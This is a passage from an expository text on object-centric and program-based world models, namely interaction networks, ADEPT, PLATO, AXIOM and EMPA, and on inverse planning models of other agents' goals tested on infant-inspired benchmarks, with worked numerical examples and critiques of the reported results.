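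The contents of a slot are harder to read. *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025) calls the final slots a disentangled summary of the scene, but the method only separates objects from one another. The scrambling argument still applies inside each slot, so the colours show which numbers describe the ball, but not which one is its height.

### Predicting motion from pairs

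Once each object has its own numbers, one rule of motion can serve them all. An *interaction network*, a design from 2016, computes the effect of every object on every other and adds up the effects. Battaglia and colleagues later treated it as one member of a larger family, graph networks. If xᵢ is the state of object i, the calculation is

mᵢⱼ = φ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Mᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ

xᵢ′ = ψ(xᵢ, Mᵢ)

The network φ computes the *message* mᵢⱼ, which is the effect of object j on object i. The network ψ predicts object i's next state from its current state and the sum of the messages it receives.

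Suppose three balls sit on a line at 0, 1 and 3 m. A spring with a natural length of 1 m joins each pair and pulls with 1 newton of force per metre of stretch. The ball at 1 m should receive a message of 0 from the ball at 0 m, because the spring between them is not stretched, and +1 newton from the ball at 3 m. The ball at 3 m should receive −2 newtons from the ball at 0 m and −1 newton from the ball at 1 m, a total of −3 newtons.

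Renumbering the balls changes only the order of the predictions, whatever the weights, so the network is equivariant to reordering. The same φ and ψ can also run on any number of objects. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) reports that its model generalised better to systems with more bodies than those in its training data. But the design does not guarantee that the balls at 1 m and 3 m pull on each other equally hard. To check whether the model conserves momentum, an engineer has to compare the two messages.

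### Recovering a force law from the messages

In 2019, Miles Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks to predict the motion of simulated bodies that interacted through gravity or springs. The networks' messages turned out to be equivalent to the true forces. Cranmer's group extended the method in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020).

The result depends on keeping the messages small, because a message of a hundred numbers can encode the same information in many different ways. Cranmer and colleagues either limited the number of entries or added an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the entries' absolute values and so shrinks unneeded entries towards zero. The messages then became linear transformations of the true force, with each entry a weighted sum of the force's components.

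The summing step explains why the transformation is linear. Suppose forces act along a line, and the message for a force f is a single number T(f). The network ψ receives only the sum of the messages and has to compute the total force from it. If T(f) = 2f, forces of 3 and 4 give messages of 6 and 8, and half their sum is 7, which is correct. If T(f) = f³, the same forces give 27 + 64 = 91. But a single force of about 4.5 also gives 91, so ψ cannot distinguish a total force of 7 from one of 4.5. For the sum to determine the total force, T(f₁) + T(f₂) has to equal T(f₁ + f₂), apart from a fixed offset. The only smooth functions that satisfy this have the form T(f) = af + b, where a and b are constants. Summing therefore rules out most of the reversible transformations that an ordinary latent state allows.

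Cranmer and colleagues then applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Suppose a message has size 12 when two bodies are 1 m apart, 3 at 2 m and 0.75 at 4 m. The search rejects 12/r, which gives 12, 6 and 3, and accepts 12/r², which fits all three. The search is manageable because it covers one pair of bodies at a time. The search recovers the form of the law but not its strength, because training can multiply every message by a constant that ψ divides out.

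They also tried a Hamiltonian version, in which the total energy is a sum of terms for single bodies and for pairs, and used the same search to find formulas for the energies.

The formula describes the network's messages and may not describe nature. For gravity and springs, anyone can compare it with the textbook law. Cranmer and colleagues also report a new law for dark matter, which has to be tested by its predictions because there is no textbook law to compare it with. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer without pairwise messages on orbits, and it yielded no consistent law of gravity. But they fitted their formulas to the transformer's outputs rather than to messages, so the comparison does not show that pairwise structure alone explains the different results.

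### ADEPT: learned vision with a supplied physics engine

Cranmer's networks received the states of the bodies directly, but a robot has to infer them from video, even when one object hides another. Smith, Mei and colleagues, including Spelke, Tenenbaum and Ullman, designed ADEPT, which does this by combining a learned vision system with a physics engine. They presented it in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations* (2019).

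ADEPT's vision system learns to pick out each object and report its type, size, position, velocity and rotation. It treats large, thin objects as boxes and everything else, such as a toy rabbit, as ellipsoids. This discards much of the detail of an object's shape, but it helps ADEPT handle shapes it has never seen.

To follow hidden objects, ADEPT uses a particle filter. It keeps many complete guesses about the scene, called particles, each with a weight, and updates them at every frame:

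1. The physics engine moves the objects in each particle forward, with some randomness.
2. With very low probability, an object in a particle appears, disappears or changes velocity for no physical reason.
3. ADEPT compares each particle with what the vision system found and gives more weight to the particles that match.
4. It calculates a surprise score, −log p, where p is the probability that the particles gave to the new observation.

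Suppose particles with 99% of the weight include a ball behind a screen, and the rest include no ball. If the screen drops and the ball is there, the surprise is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. If the ball is missing, the surprise is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, and the particles without a ball then carry all the weight. Without step 2, there would be no such particles, and the filter could not recover from an impossible event.

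Smith and colleagues trained ADEPT's vision system on 1,000 videos of objects moving without collisions or impossible events. They tested ADEPT on 1,512 videos in eight scenarios, several based on infant experiments such as the rotating screen. Every object other than the screens was new to the system. The score was the share of matched pairs in which the impossible video produced more surprise than the possible one, so guessing would score 50%.

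ADEPT scored 79% on average. Three neural networks without explicit objects scored 63%, 57% and 47%, and only ADEPT beat chance in all eight scenarios. One of the other networks scored 84% on the longer version of the rotating screen, against ADEPT's 73%. Sixty people also rated a selection of the videos, and ADEPT came close to human performance in six of the eight scenarios.

This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of representing objects, because ADEPT also had a physics engine and the other networks did not. It does show how readable states help people diagnose errors. In one failure, a screen swung through an object and ADEPT registered little surprise. Its particles showed that the vision system had misjudged the screen's angle, so the object still had room underneath. In another, a ball turned up on the wrong side of a wall. The vision system located it correctly, but the particles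 kept it on the original side because the matching rule used only the distance between the two positions, which was short, and ignored the wall. An engineer can fix the vision system and the matching rule separately.

### PLATO: learning the physics once the objects are given

PLATO, which Luis Piloto and colleagues presented in 2022, has no physics engine. Its designers supplied the correct outline of every object in every frame and matched each object's outlines across frames. PLATO has eight object codes of 16 numbers each. It learned from video what to store in each code, and it used a kind of interaction network with a memory for each object to learn how objects move and affect one another.

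The training set contained 300,000 short simulated videos of things rolling, falling, colliding and going into containers, none of which showed the test events. For each of five principles, the researchers made 5,000 sets of two possible and two impossible videos. They made each impossible video by joining the start of one possible video to the end of another at a frame the two shared. Every frame and every pair of neighbouring frames in an impossible video therefore also occurred in a possible one, so a model could detect the violation only by remembering what had happened earlier.

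Surprise was the total error in the predicted pixels. PLATO was compared with a network that stored the whole scene in a single code of 128 numbers, as many as in PLATO's eight codes combined. That network's motion predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's.

| Principle | PLATO | Single code |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity: objects don't jump from place to place | 89% | 71% |
| Inertia: objects don't change direction for no reason | 73% | 69% |
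| Solidity: objects don't pass through each other | 72% | 50% |
| Persistence: objects don't vanish | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness: objects keep properties such as shape | 66% | 49% |

Each figure is the share of sets in which the impossible videos produced more surprise, averaged over five training runs. The single-code network's two better scores varied widely between runs. PLATO also passed three of ADEPT's tests without further training, with scores from 77% to 97%.

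Scientific American quoted Hespos, who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, as saying that learning from experience "goes far. But only so far." She took PLATO's advantage as confirmation of the research on babies. The result also gives empiricism some support, because PLATO had no built-in rule about solidity or continuity and learned to expect both from video. But it needed representations of objects first, and the experiment doesn't show where a baby would get them.

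The main weakness of the comparison is that it relies on correct outlines. An agent that has to find objects itself will make mistakes, and PLATO's scores do not measure how much those mistakes would matter. The researchers reply that outlines alone are not enough, because PLATO showed no effect before its motion predictor was trained. This proves that learning was necessary, but not that it would have succeeded with worse outlines.

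They also report that PLATO needed little experience, reaching an average score of 75% after 50,000 videos, which they equate to 28 hours. But they equate the full 300,000 videos to 52 days, which would make 50,000 videos almost nine days. The two figures must rest on different conversions, so neither supports a precise comparison with an infant.

PLATO's surprise scores would be a poor way for a robot to detect physically impossible events. For solidity, the gap in surprise between impossible and matched possible videos was 0.009 of their combined surprise, so an impossible video produced only about 2% more surprise than its match. That difference is detectable when the videos are otherwise the same, but a robot in a kitchen has no matched video to compare with. A person can see which object a PLATO code belongs to and decode it into a picture, but the code's 16 numbers have no labels, whereas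 ADEPT's particles represent positions and velocities explicitly.

### AXIOM: an agent made of four mixture models

Unlike ADEPT and PLATO, which only observe scenes, the agent described in *AXIOM* (2025), from the AI company VERSES, also acts. It learns to play simple arcade games from pixels without a neural network. The agent consists of four *mixture models*, which sort data into clusters and describe each cluster with a few numbers.

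| Mixture model | What it sorts | What a cluster represents |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Pixels, by colour and position | An object |
| Identity | Objects, by colour and shape | A type of object, such as a paddle |
| Transition | Movements from one frame to the next | A rule of motion, such as free flight |
| Recurrent | Situations, including the nearest object, the action and the reward | When a rule of motion applies |

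Each object has ten numbers with fixed meanings: two for position, two for velocity, three for colour, two for width and height, and one for how long the object has gone unseen. Fixed formulas connect colour, position and size to the pixels, so the scrambling problem does not arise.

The rules of motion are linear. A ball in free flight at position p with velocity v follows the rule p′ = p + v, v′ = v. When it bounces back along its path, the rule is p′ = p − v, v′ = −v. The recurrent model selects which rule to apply. For instance, one of its clusters might link "a ball close to a paddle" with the bounce rule.

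**Growing and merging.** AXIOM starts with almost no clusters and adds them as it plays. When new data y arrive, it finds the existing cluster c that explains them best and uses it if

p(y | c) ≥ α × p₀(y)

where p₀(y) is the probability of the data under an empty cluster. Otherwise it creates a new cluster, up to a fixed limit. A small α makes new clusters rare. All four models grow in this way, and AXIOM never adjusts a rule of motion after creating it.

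A separate cluster for every event would not help with new events, so every 500 frames AXIOM looks for similar clusters to merge in its recurrent model, the only one of its four models that merges clusters. It merges two clusters if the result predicts rewards and rules of motion at least as well on data that the model generates. For example, if the agent has lost a point when the ball hit the bottom of the screen at three places, merging those clusters lets it predict a loss anywhere along that stretch. In the game Hunt, the agent scored 206 with merging and 48 without.

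**Planning.** At each step, the planner simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions and scores each one as

score = Σₜ 0.99ᵗ × (rewardₜ + 0.1 × information gainₜ)

Information gain measures how much an outcome would change the recurrent model's estimates. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. At the first step, an information gain of 5 with no reward contributes 0.5, more than a reward of 0.4 with no information gain. An observer can calculate the contributions of reward and information gain to see whether the agent moved to win points or to collect information.

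**Results.** The VERSES team compared AXIOM with BBF, which learns the value of actions without a world model, and DreamerV3, which has a neural world model. Each agent played ten games for 10,000 steps, in ten separate runs. These are the average total rewards:

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
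| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

*AXIOM* claims higher or equal average reward in every game, but in its own figures the AXIOM agent averages less than both baselines on Cross and Drive. On Cross, where the player has to get across a road full of cars, removing information gain from the planner raised the agent's score from −68 to −7, so the search for information probably did more harm there than the world model. The same change raised its score on Drive to −32, and both new scores beat both baselines.

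AXIOM's lead on Gold and Hunt is too large to dismiss, but the test suited it. The team that built AXIOM also designed the games, using single-coloured objects that a simple cluster of pixels describes well. BBF and DreamerV3 received smaller versions of the images, and they improved with longer training in games where they had done no better than chance. The experiment is therefore evidence of fast learning in simple worlds made of objects.

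**Reading the clusters.** In the game Impact, the player has to keep a ball from getting past. The researchers plotted the recurrent model's clusters on the game screen, green where the model predicted a reward and red where it predicted a penalty. A red cluster lay along the bottom, where a missed ball ends up. They could also plot the agent's simulated futures as coloured objects moving across the screen. But the clusters are regions in a space of numbers, not written rules like those of EMPA, a game-playing agent whose world model is a program.

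The researchers then changed every object's shape or colour halfway through the game Explode. New shapes had little effect, because the identity model still recognised the types. When the colours changed, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to relearn how they moved, so its score dipped before it recovered. Because the types were readable, the researchers could see the cause and fix it by having the identity model use only shape for a while, though this required someone to give AXIOM the information that colours might change.

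The team acknowledges that people engineered AXIOM's priors and that the agent did not discover them. Some are quite specific. An object can interact only with its nearest neighbour, and only within a certain distance. Tuning that distance for each game raised the score on most of them. Another prior gives each visible object a 1% chance of disappearing in every frame, which suits arcade games better than physical settings such as warehouses.

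### Clutter and substances

Real photographs are harder to divide into objects than arcade screens. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Shepherding Slots to Objects* that background noise can distract slots from objects, and that learning from single images gives inconsistent results. Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) add in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that existing slot methods are too sensitive to low-level features. This sensitivity is a natural result of training slots to reconstruct pixels. A slot that collects everything brown can help reconstruct a picture of a wooden spoon on a wooden table, even though it merges the spoon with the table.

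One remedy, used by a method called DINOSAUR, is to reconstruct not the image's pixels but the features that a large pretrained network computes from them. *QASA* credits this change with helping slots scale to real images. But Tian and colleagues point out that such methods can't fine-tune the encoder that produces the features, because the features must stay the same throughout training. Video gives another clue about which parts belong to the same object, because those parts usually move together. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes extensions of slot attention that learn to predict how pixels move or how far away they are.

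Better training does not help when a scene has no definite number of objects. When a cook pours milk into a bowl, the milk in the jug, the stream and the milk in the bowl could be one object or three. A piece of dough becomes two objects when somebody tears it in half. AXIOM's description of an object includes width and height but not folds or bends, so it would be much the same for a coiled rope and a round mat of the same size and colour.

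Graph-network simulations of water or sand usually divide the material into thousands of particles and pass messages between neighbours. Every particle has a readable position, and a person can test the rule for a pair of particles. But no entry in the model represents a puddle as a whole, so predicting whether the puddle will reach an electrical socket requires a calculation over all the particles.

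### Whether slots are still needed

Large segmentation models can now outline the objects in most photographs. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) discusses whether these models have made slot learning largely unnecessary. An engineer can run such a model, cut out each object and encode it separately. PLATO did much the same, using perfect outlines from a simulator.

A person checking an agent can lay an object's outline over the image and see if it fits, whether the outline came from slot attention or from a segmentation model. With a ready-made segmentation model, engineers can also measure its errors before they connect it to a world model.

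However, outlines do less than slots were meant to do. A world model also has to track objects while they are hidden and predict how they affect one another, and PLATO had to learn to predict these effects even with perfect outlines. Large video models may learn to do both without slots. If so, the main reason to use slots would be that people can see which numbers belong to which object.

A segmentation model's outlines can also fail to match the objects a robot can move, even when they are right for a photograph. The model may outline a drawer and its handle separately, although they move as one, or a stack of plates as a single thing, although the robot can lift the top plate alone. Under Spelke's principle of cohesion, an object is whatever moves as a connected whole. A still picture doesn't always show which parts move together, but a robot can find out by, for example, pulling the drawer's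 handle.

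## Goals and costs as the units for reasoning about other agents

A robot can learn how a drawer moves by pulling it, but pulling it doesn't reveal which drawer a cook will open next. A rolling ball's next position follows from its present position, its velocity and the forces on it, but a cook standing in the middle of the kitchen may walk to the fridge or the sink, depending on what the cook wants.

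*Inverse planning* builds goals into the observer's model. The designer assumes that other agents plan by weighing the rewards of reaching something against the costs of getting there. The observer then reasons backwards from the actions it sees to the goals that would explain them. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed this as a theory of how people understand one another.

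### Infants and efficient action

Experiments on infants support the assumption. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1995 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues in which 12-month-olds repeatedly saw a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large circle. After the experimenters removed the obstacle, the infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, although the jump was the familiar movement. Liu and Spelke (2017) reported that six-month-olds already expect agents to keep costs down. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked for an average of 10.3 seconds when an agent took the costlier of two ways to a goal, and 8.1 seconds when it took the easier one.

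Infants also connect goals with objects. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, five- and nine-month-olds watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys switched places, the infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball.

Infants can also use the link between goals, surroundings and actions to infer an agent's values or surroundings from its actions. The ten-month-olds in Spelke's account worked out what an agent valued from how much effort it made. Other infants saw an agent jump behind a screen and inferred that the screen hid an obstacle. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) presented an early computer model of inverse planning, which likewise inferred an agent's goal and then predicted what the agent would do when its surroundings changed.

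### Working backwards from a choice

The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The last term is the observer's belief before seeing anything. The middle term is the probability that an agent with that goal would act as this one did, and the model of planning supplies it. The ∝ sign means the observer rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a cook can take jar A from a high shelf, at a cost of 3, or jar B from the counter, at a cost of 1. The utility U of each jar is its reward minus its cost. A common assumption is that choices follow a softmax:

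P(A) = exp(U_A / T) / (exp(U_A / T) + exp(U_B / T))

The temperature T measures how random the cook's choices are. When T is near zero, the cook almost always takes the better option, and when T is very high, the cook picks each option about equally often. In this example T is 1.

The observer starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the jars are worth the same to the cook or that A is worth 4 more. Under the first hypothesis, A's utility is 2 lower than B's, and the cook takes A with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12%. Under the second, A's utility is 2 higher, and the probability is 88%. The cook takes A. Because the hypotheses started equally likely and these two probabilities add up to 1, the observer now gives 12% to the first hypothesis and 88% to the second. If both jars were on the counter the next day, the observer would predict that the cook takes A with a probability of 92%.

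Anyone who doubts the conclusion can change one assumption at a time and redo the sum.

| Objection | Probability that A is worth 4 more |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Most cooks have no favourite, so the hypotheses should start at 9 to 1 | 45% |
| The cook is tall, so reaching A costs only 1 | 66% |
| The cook was distracted, so the temperature is 4 | 62% |
| The cook didn't know that jar B was there | 50% |

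A person can settle some of these objections by measurement, such as timing how long the cook takes to reach the shelf. The cook's choice alone can't settle them, because it depends only on the difference in reward minus the difference in cost. A cook who values jar A 4 units more than the other jar and finds it 2 units harder to reach makes the same choice as one who values the jars equally and finds A 2 units easier to reach. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* acknowledges a similar ambiguity, since the toddlers may have responded to the difficulty of a task or to how much the struggling agent seemed to want the result.

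### Built-in planning against learned prediction

Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021), in *AGENT*, tested whether building in this kind of planning helps. Their benchmark has 8,400 short animations of simple shapes moving among walls, ramps and gaps. Each trial first shows how an agent usually behaves. A test video then shows it acting either consistently or surprisingly, in one of four scenarios:

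- **Goal preferences.** The agent has always gone to one of two objects, and now goes to the other.
- **Action efficiency.** The agent has gone round or over an obstacle, and still does so when the obstacle has gone.
- **Unobserved constraints.** The agent takes a curved path behind a screen, and the screen falls to show nothing that would justify the curve.
- **Cost-reward trade-offs.** The agent has crossed a harder obstacle for one object than for the other, yet chooses the other when it can have either.

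The score is the share of video pairs in which a model correctly identifies the more surprising video, as in ADEPT's tests. Individual adults get about 91% right.

The model with built-in structure, BIPaCK, rebuilds each scene in a physics engine, with spheres for the agent and objects and boxes for the obstacles. It then tries different object rewards and movement costs, where cost is a weighted sum of the forces needed. For each combination, a planner finds the path with the highest reward after costs. BIPaCK gives more weight to combinations whose paths are close to the one the agent took. Its surprise score for the test video is the average distance between the paths it predicts and the agent's actual path.

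The learned model, ToMnet-G, is a graph network that compresses the agent's earlier behaviour into a list of unlabelled numbers and uses them to predict a path. When training covered every type of trial, ToMnet-G scored 90% and BIPaCK 96%. When Shu and colleagues tested both models on a type of trial left out of training, ToMnet-G fell to 65% and BIPaCK to 94%. When they left out a whole scenario, ToMnet-G scored 71% and BIPaCK 94%.

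In one type of trial, the surprising agent passes through a wall. When ToMnet-G was trained without this type of trial, it ranked the videos correctly only 5% of the time. A network would make this error if it had learned that agents take short paths but not that walls stop them. BIPaCK scored 100% because its physics engine prevents agents from passing through walls.

BIPaCK's worst failures were also easy to trace. For some low walls, it predicted that the agent would walk around, but the agent jumped over. Shu and colleagues found that BIPaCK had learned the wrong costs of movement. These costs are explicit weights, so an engineer can look them up and correct them.

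The comparison favours BIPaCK in two ways. Both models received the true positions and shapes of everything in the scene, which a robot would have to work out from its camera. The animated agents were also scripted to pursue an assigned favourite by a sensible route, as BIPaCK assumes agents do. The adults' ratings show that people expect such behaviour from a moving shape, but they don't show that people behave that way themselves.

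### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues designed a harder test of generalisation, in which small shapes move around a grid seen from above. The observer watches an agent in eight videos and then sees a test video. The benchmark supplies 28,000 training episodes, but the test combines ideas that these episodes present only separately. In one set of episodes, for example, the agent chooses between two objects right beside it, while in another it travels a long way to a single object.

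Three neural networks learned the training tasks but failed much of the test. On the preference task, which resembles Woodward's experiment, one network scored 26%, far below chance, because it predicted that the agent would return to the same place instead of the same object. The other two mostly predicted that the agent would go to the closer object.

*Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022) applies inverse planning to the same tasks. Its model, HBToM, estimates how likely each agent is to choose each object and how efficiently the agent moves. For example, suppose the model starts as if it had seen an agent choose each of two objects once. After the agent makes eight trips to the blue object, the counts are 9 and 1, so the model assigns a 90% probability to blue on the next trip, and a trip to red would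 be surprising. If walls surround the blue object, the model removes it from the options and assigns 100% to red, so the same trip is not surprising.

HBToM also divides surprise into three parts. The first two measure how far the estimates of the agent's goal and efficiency move during the test video, and the third measures how poorly the model explains the video. The model converts each part into a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiplies the three. If a video gets 0.9 for goal, 0.1 for efficiency and 0.9 for the third part, the product is about 0.08, and a person can see that the low score came from the agent's route rather than its destination.

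Neural networks have also improved. Hein and Diepold (2022) tried a video transformer in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, and Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024) combined a graph network with a transformer in IRENE, the model presented in *Neural Reasoning about Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions*. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

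| Task | Original three networks | Video transformer | IRENE | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps its favourite object | 26–48 | 81 | 49 | 99.7 |
| A new agent may have a different favourite | 48–50 | 49 | 75 | 99 |
| An agent settles for another object if walls block its favourite | 74–82 | 86 | 86 | 99.7 |
| Agents move efficiently, unless they have not done so before | 83–89 | 77 | 95 | 96 |
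| An agent fetches a key only if it needs one | 67–80 | 85 | 72 | 98.5 |

No learned network does well on both of the first two tasks, although a model that represented each agent's preferences should pass both. Hein and Diepold found in their error analysis that their transformer exploited peculiarities of the training data.

HBToM's lead comes partly from how it was scored. Bortoletto and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it makes strong assumptions and because its designers tuned its plausibility ratings on artificial data that resembled the test. The networks' ratings were based only on their prediction errors. Like IRENE, HBToM also took the positions of agents and objects directly as input.

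All these models date from 2021 to 2024, so their scores don't show how well the general-purpose models of 2026 would do. More recently, *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) reports that early concepts of animacy and goals improve a model's later learning.

### What the infants did

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, split the benchmark into six tasks and showed its videos to 58 eleven-month-olds over video calls. The infants looked longer at the unexpected outcome in only two tasks, when an agent switched to a new object and when an efficient agent took a needless detour. The infants may have failed the task involving a key because they had never handled one like it, and other tasks because the layout of the walls changed.

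The three original networks matched the infants so badly that a hypothetical model that gave every video the same surprise score came closer to the infants' pattern than any of them. HBToM separates expected from unexpected videos almost perfectly on all the tasks, but it doesn't resemble these infants either. Its score shows that it follows the principles the benchmark's designers drew from earlier infant research.

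One of those principles is in doubt. The benchmark counts a model as correct if it stops predicting efficient movement from an agent that has wandered before. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants still expect such an agent to be efficient in new surroundings. Their evidence is weak because it rests on finding no reliable difference between the infants' reactions to efficient and inefficient agents.

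### When the observed agent is not rational

The most serious objection to inverse planning is that people and machines often don't weigh rewards against costs as it assumes. People forget what is in the cupboard, follow habits and misjudge distances. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns right at every wall has no preference for the right-hand side of the room. An observer that assumes rational choice will still attribute that preference to it, even though every step of the observer's calculation can be read.

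Repetition makes this worse. Suppose the cook values both jars equally but has never noticed jar B. Each time the cook reaches for A, the observer's odds that A is worth 4 more than B rise by a factor of 7.4. After five mornings, the observer is more than 99.99% sure of this false difference in value.

One reply is to estimate how rational the agent is instead of assuming it, as HBToM does with its efficiency parameter β, the inverse of the temperature. Suppose the direct route to an object costs 5 and a detour costs 8. An agent with β = 1 takes the detour about 5% of the time, while an agent with β = 0 chooses at random and takes it half the time. If the observer starts out considering the two equally likely, seeing one detour raises the probability that the agent is random to 91%, and further detours are then not very surprising. This works for random errors, but the cook who never notices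 jar B makes the same error every day, which looks like a firm preference.

To handle mistakes of that kind, the observer needs a model of what the agent believes. Shu and colleagues list beliefs among the hidden states that inverse planning can infer, although their benchmark doesn't test for false ones. In the jar example, the observer could add a third hypothesis, that the jars are worth the same but the cook doesn't know about B. A cook who doesn't know about B is certain to take A. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, then after the cook takes A once, the probabilities are 6% for "worth the same", 44% for "worth 4 more" and 50% for "doesn't know". The observer has a reason to check, for instance by pointing out jar B. If the cook then takes A again, the probability of "worth 4 more" rises to 85%.

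A designer can also give the imagined planner limited foresight. Someone who walks into a dead-end corridor and back out looks irrational to an observer that assumes perfect planning, unless the dead end held something worth fetching. If the observer assumes a planner that plans only a few steps ahead, it can explain the same walk as a mistake on the way to a goal elsewhere.

Each addition lets the model explain more behaviour, which makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. In the extreme case, more observation cannot help. An agent with exactly the opposite preferences to the cook's, including those about effort, would make the same choices as the cook if it always tended towards the option it liked least. HBToM excludes such agents by allowing only positive values of β. This is sensible, but it is the designer's assumption, and observed behaviour cannot confirm it.

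A more practical limit, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is that somebody has to write the models of the surroundings and of planning, which gets harder as the models become more realistic. BIPaCK, for instance, assumes that every goal is an object to reach. A cook who is wiping the counter or pacing while on the phone has no such goal, so the model would have to explain the behavior as an attempt to reach the nearest jar or pan.

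## World models written as programs

BIPaCK and HBToM depend on people to write their models of the environment. An agent can instead learn the rules of its environment from the results of its actions and store them as a *program-based world model*, written as explicit rules or code. A person can read such a model, run it on recorded events and edit it.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent with rewards, such as points in a game. Most methods slowly adjust the numbers in a neural network over many thousands of actions. In *theory-based reinforcement learning*, the agent searches for a set of rules that explains what it has seen, then uses those rules to simulate the results of its actions. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) proposed this approach in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* and built EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling, and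 Planning Agent. EMPA divides the world into objects, physics, agents and goals, a division based partly on research on core knowledge.

### How EMPA learns a game

EMPA plays simple two-dimensional video games. It describes each game in the Video Game Description Language, or VGDL, using rules about three things:

- **Objects.** Each type of object stays still, moves at random, flies in a straight line, or chases or avoids another type.
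- **Contacts.** When objects of two types touch, any of 14 effects can follow, such as destroying or teleporting one of them. The effect can depend on what the player is carrying.
- **Endings.** The player wins or loses when no objects of a certain type are left.

In every world model that EMPA can learn, except for ordinary movement, nothing changes without contact, so a version of Spelke's contact principle is a hard constraint on these models.

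Even with this small vocabulary, ten types of object allow more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ different games. EMPA scores candidate sets of rules with Bayes' rule, much as inverse planning scores candidate goals. It starts with every set of rules equally likely, so the scores depend only on how well the rules fit the events. A set of rules fits the contacts at a given moment if it explains every effect that occurred and predicts none that didn't. EMPA multiplies the set's score by 1 − ε if it fits and by ε if it doesn't, where ε is a small number.

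Suppose the player touches a box and the box disappears. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that exactly one of the 14 effects applies to players and boxes, and that ε is 0.01. The probability that players destroy boxes rises from 7% to 88% after one such contact and to 99.9% after two.

EMPA can learn so much from a single contact because it assumes that the same contact always has the same effect. It therefore explores by planning to bring together types of object it has not yet seen touch. When the player picks something up, EMPA tests the player's contacts again, since the new item may change their effects. If it learns that objects of some type can be removed, it tries to remove them all to find out whether that ends the game.

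The planner uses the most probable rules to simulate action sequences and looks for one that wins the game or produces an informative contact. Because wins are rare, it also gives credit for partial progress, such as collecting one of five diamonds or moving closer to the nearest diamond. If the player ends up somewhere the simulation did not predict, EMPA plans again.

### The comparison with people

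Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each game. Every object appeared as a plain block, and the colours varied at random between players, so nobody could recognise a key by its shape. The researchers measured learning efficiency as

κ = (levels won / levels in the game) × (levels won / steps taken)

An agent that wins all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, about 1,600 times as much as an agent that wins only two of them in 250,000 steps.

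EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of the human average on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat the human average on about two thirds of them. DDQN, a neural network that learns the value of each action from images of the screen, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In the game Bait, the player must push boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps, whereas DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and did not solve the others within a million.

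The performance gap between EMPA and DDQN is a poor measure of what readable rules contribute. People usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, when DDQN is still acting mostly at random, and Tsividis and colleagues do not present DDQN as a serious model of human learning. The researchers also gave EMPA a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, and identified the player and the walls. When they replaced its planned exploration with random actions, EMPA still learned explicit rules but failed about as many games as DDQN.

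The games also suited EMPA because their designers wrote them in VGDL, the language EMPA uses for its hypotheses, so the correct rules were nearly always among the ones it could find. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work as well in environments that fit its language less closely.

### Checking one rule

An invented example shows how a person could check a rule in such a model. Suppose an agent has played a game with red and blue keys and doors, and has learned that a key removes a door on contact:

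```
if player touches door and player holds any key:
    remove door
```

An engineer reads the rule and sees that it does not use colour. To check whether that matters, the engineer runs the rule on each situation in the recorded game and compares its prediction with what happened next.

| Step | Key held | Door touched | Prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | None | Red | Door stays | Door stayed |
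| 95 | Red | Red | Door disappears | Door disappeared |
| 160 | Blue | Blue | Door disappears | Door disappeared |
| 231 | Blue | Red | Door disappears | Door stayed |

Step 231 is a counterexample. The engineer changes the condition:

```
if player touches door and player holds a key of the door's colour:
    remove door
```

The edited rule predicts all four results correctly. EMPA makes similar repairs by itself. When a contact has an unexpected result, EMPA looks at what the player is carrying and adds the simplest condition that would explain the difference, such as holding at least one red key.

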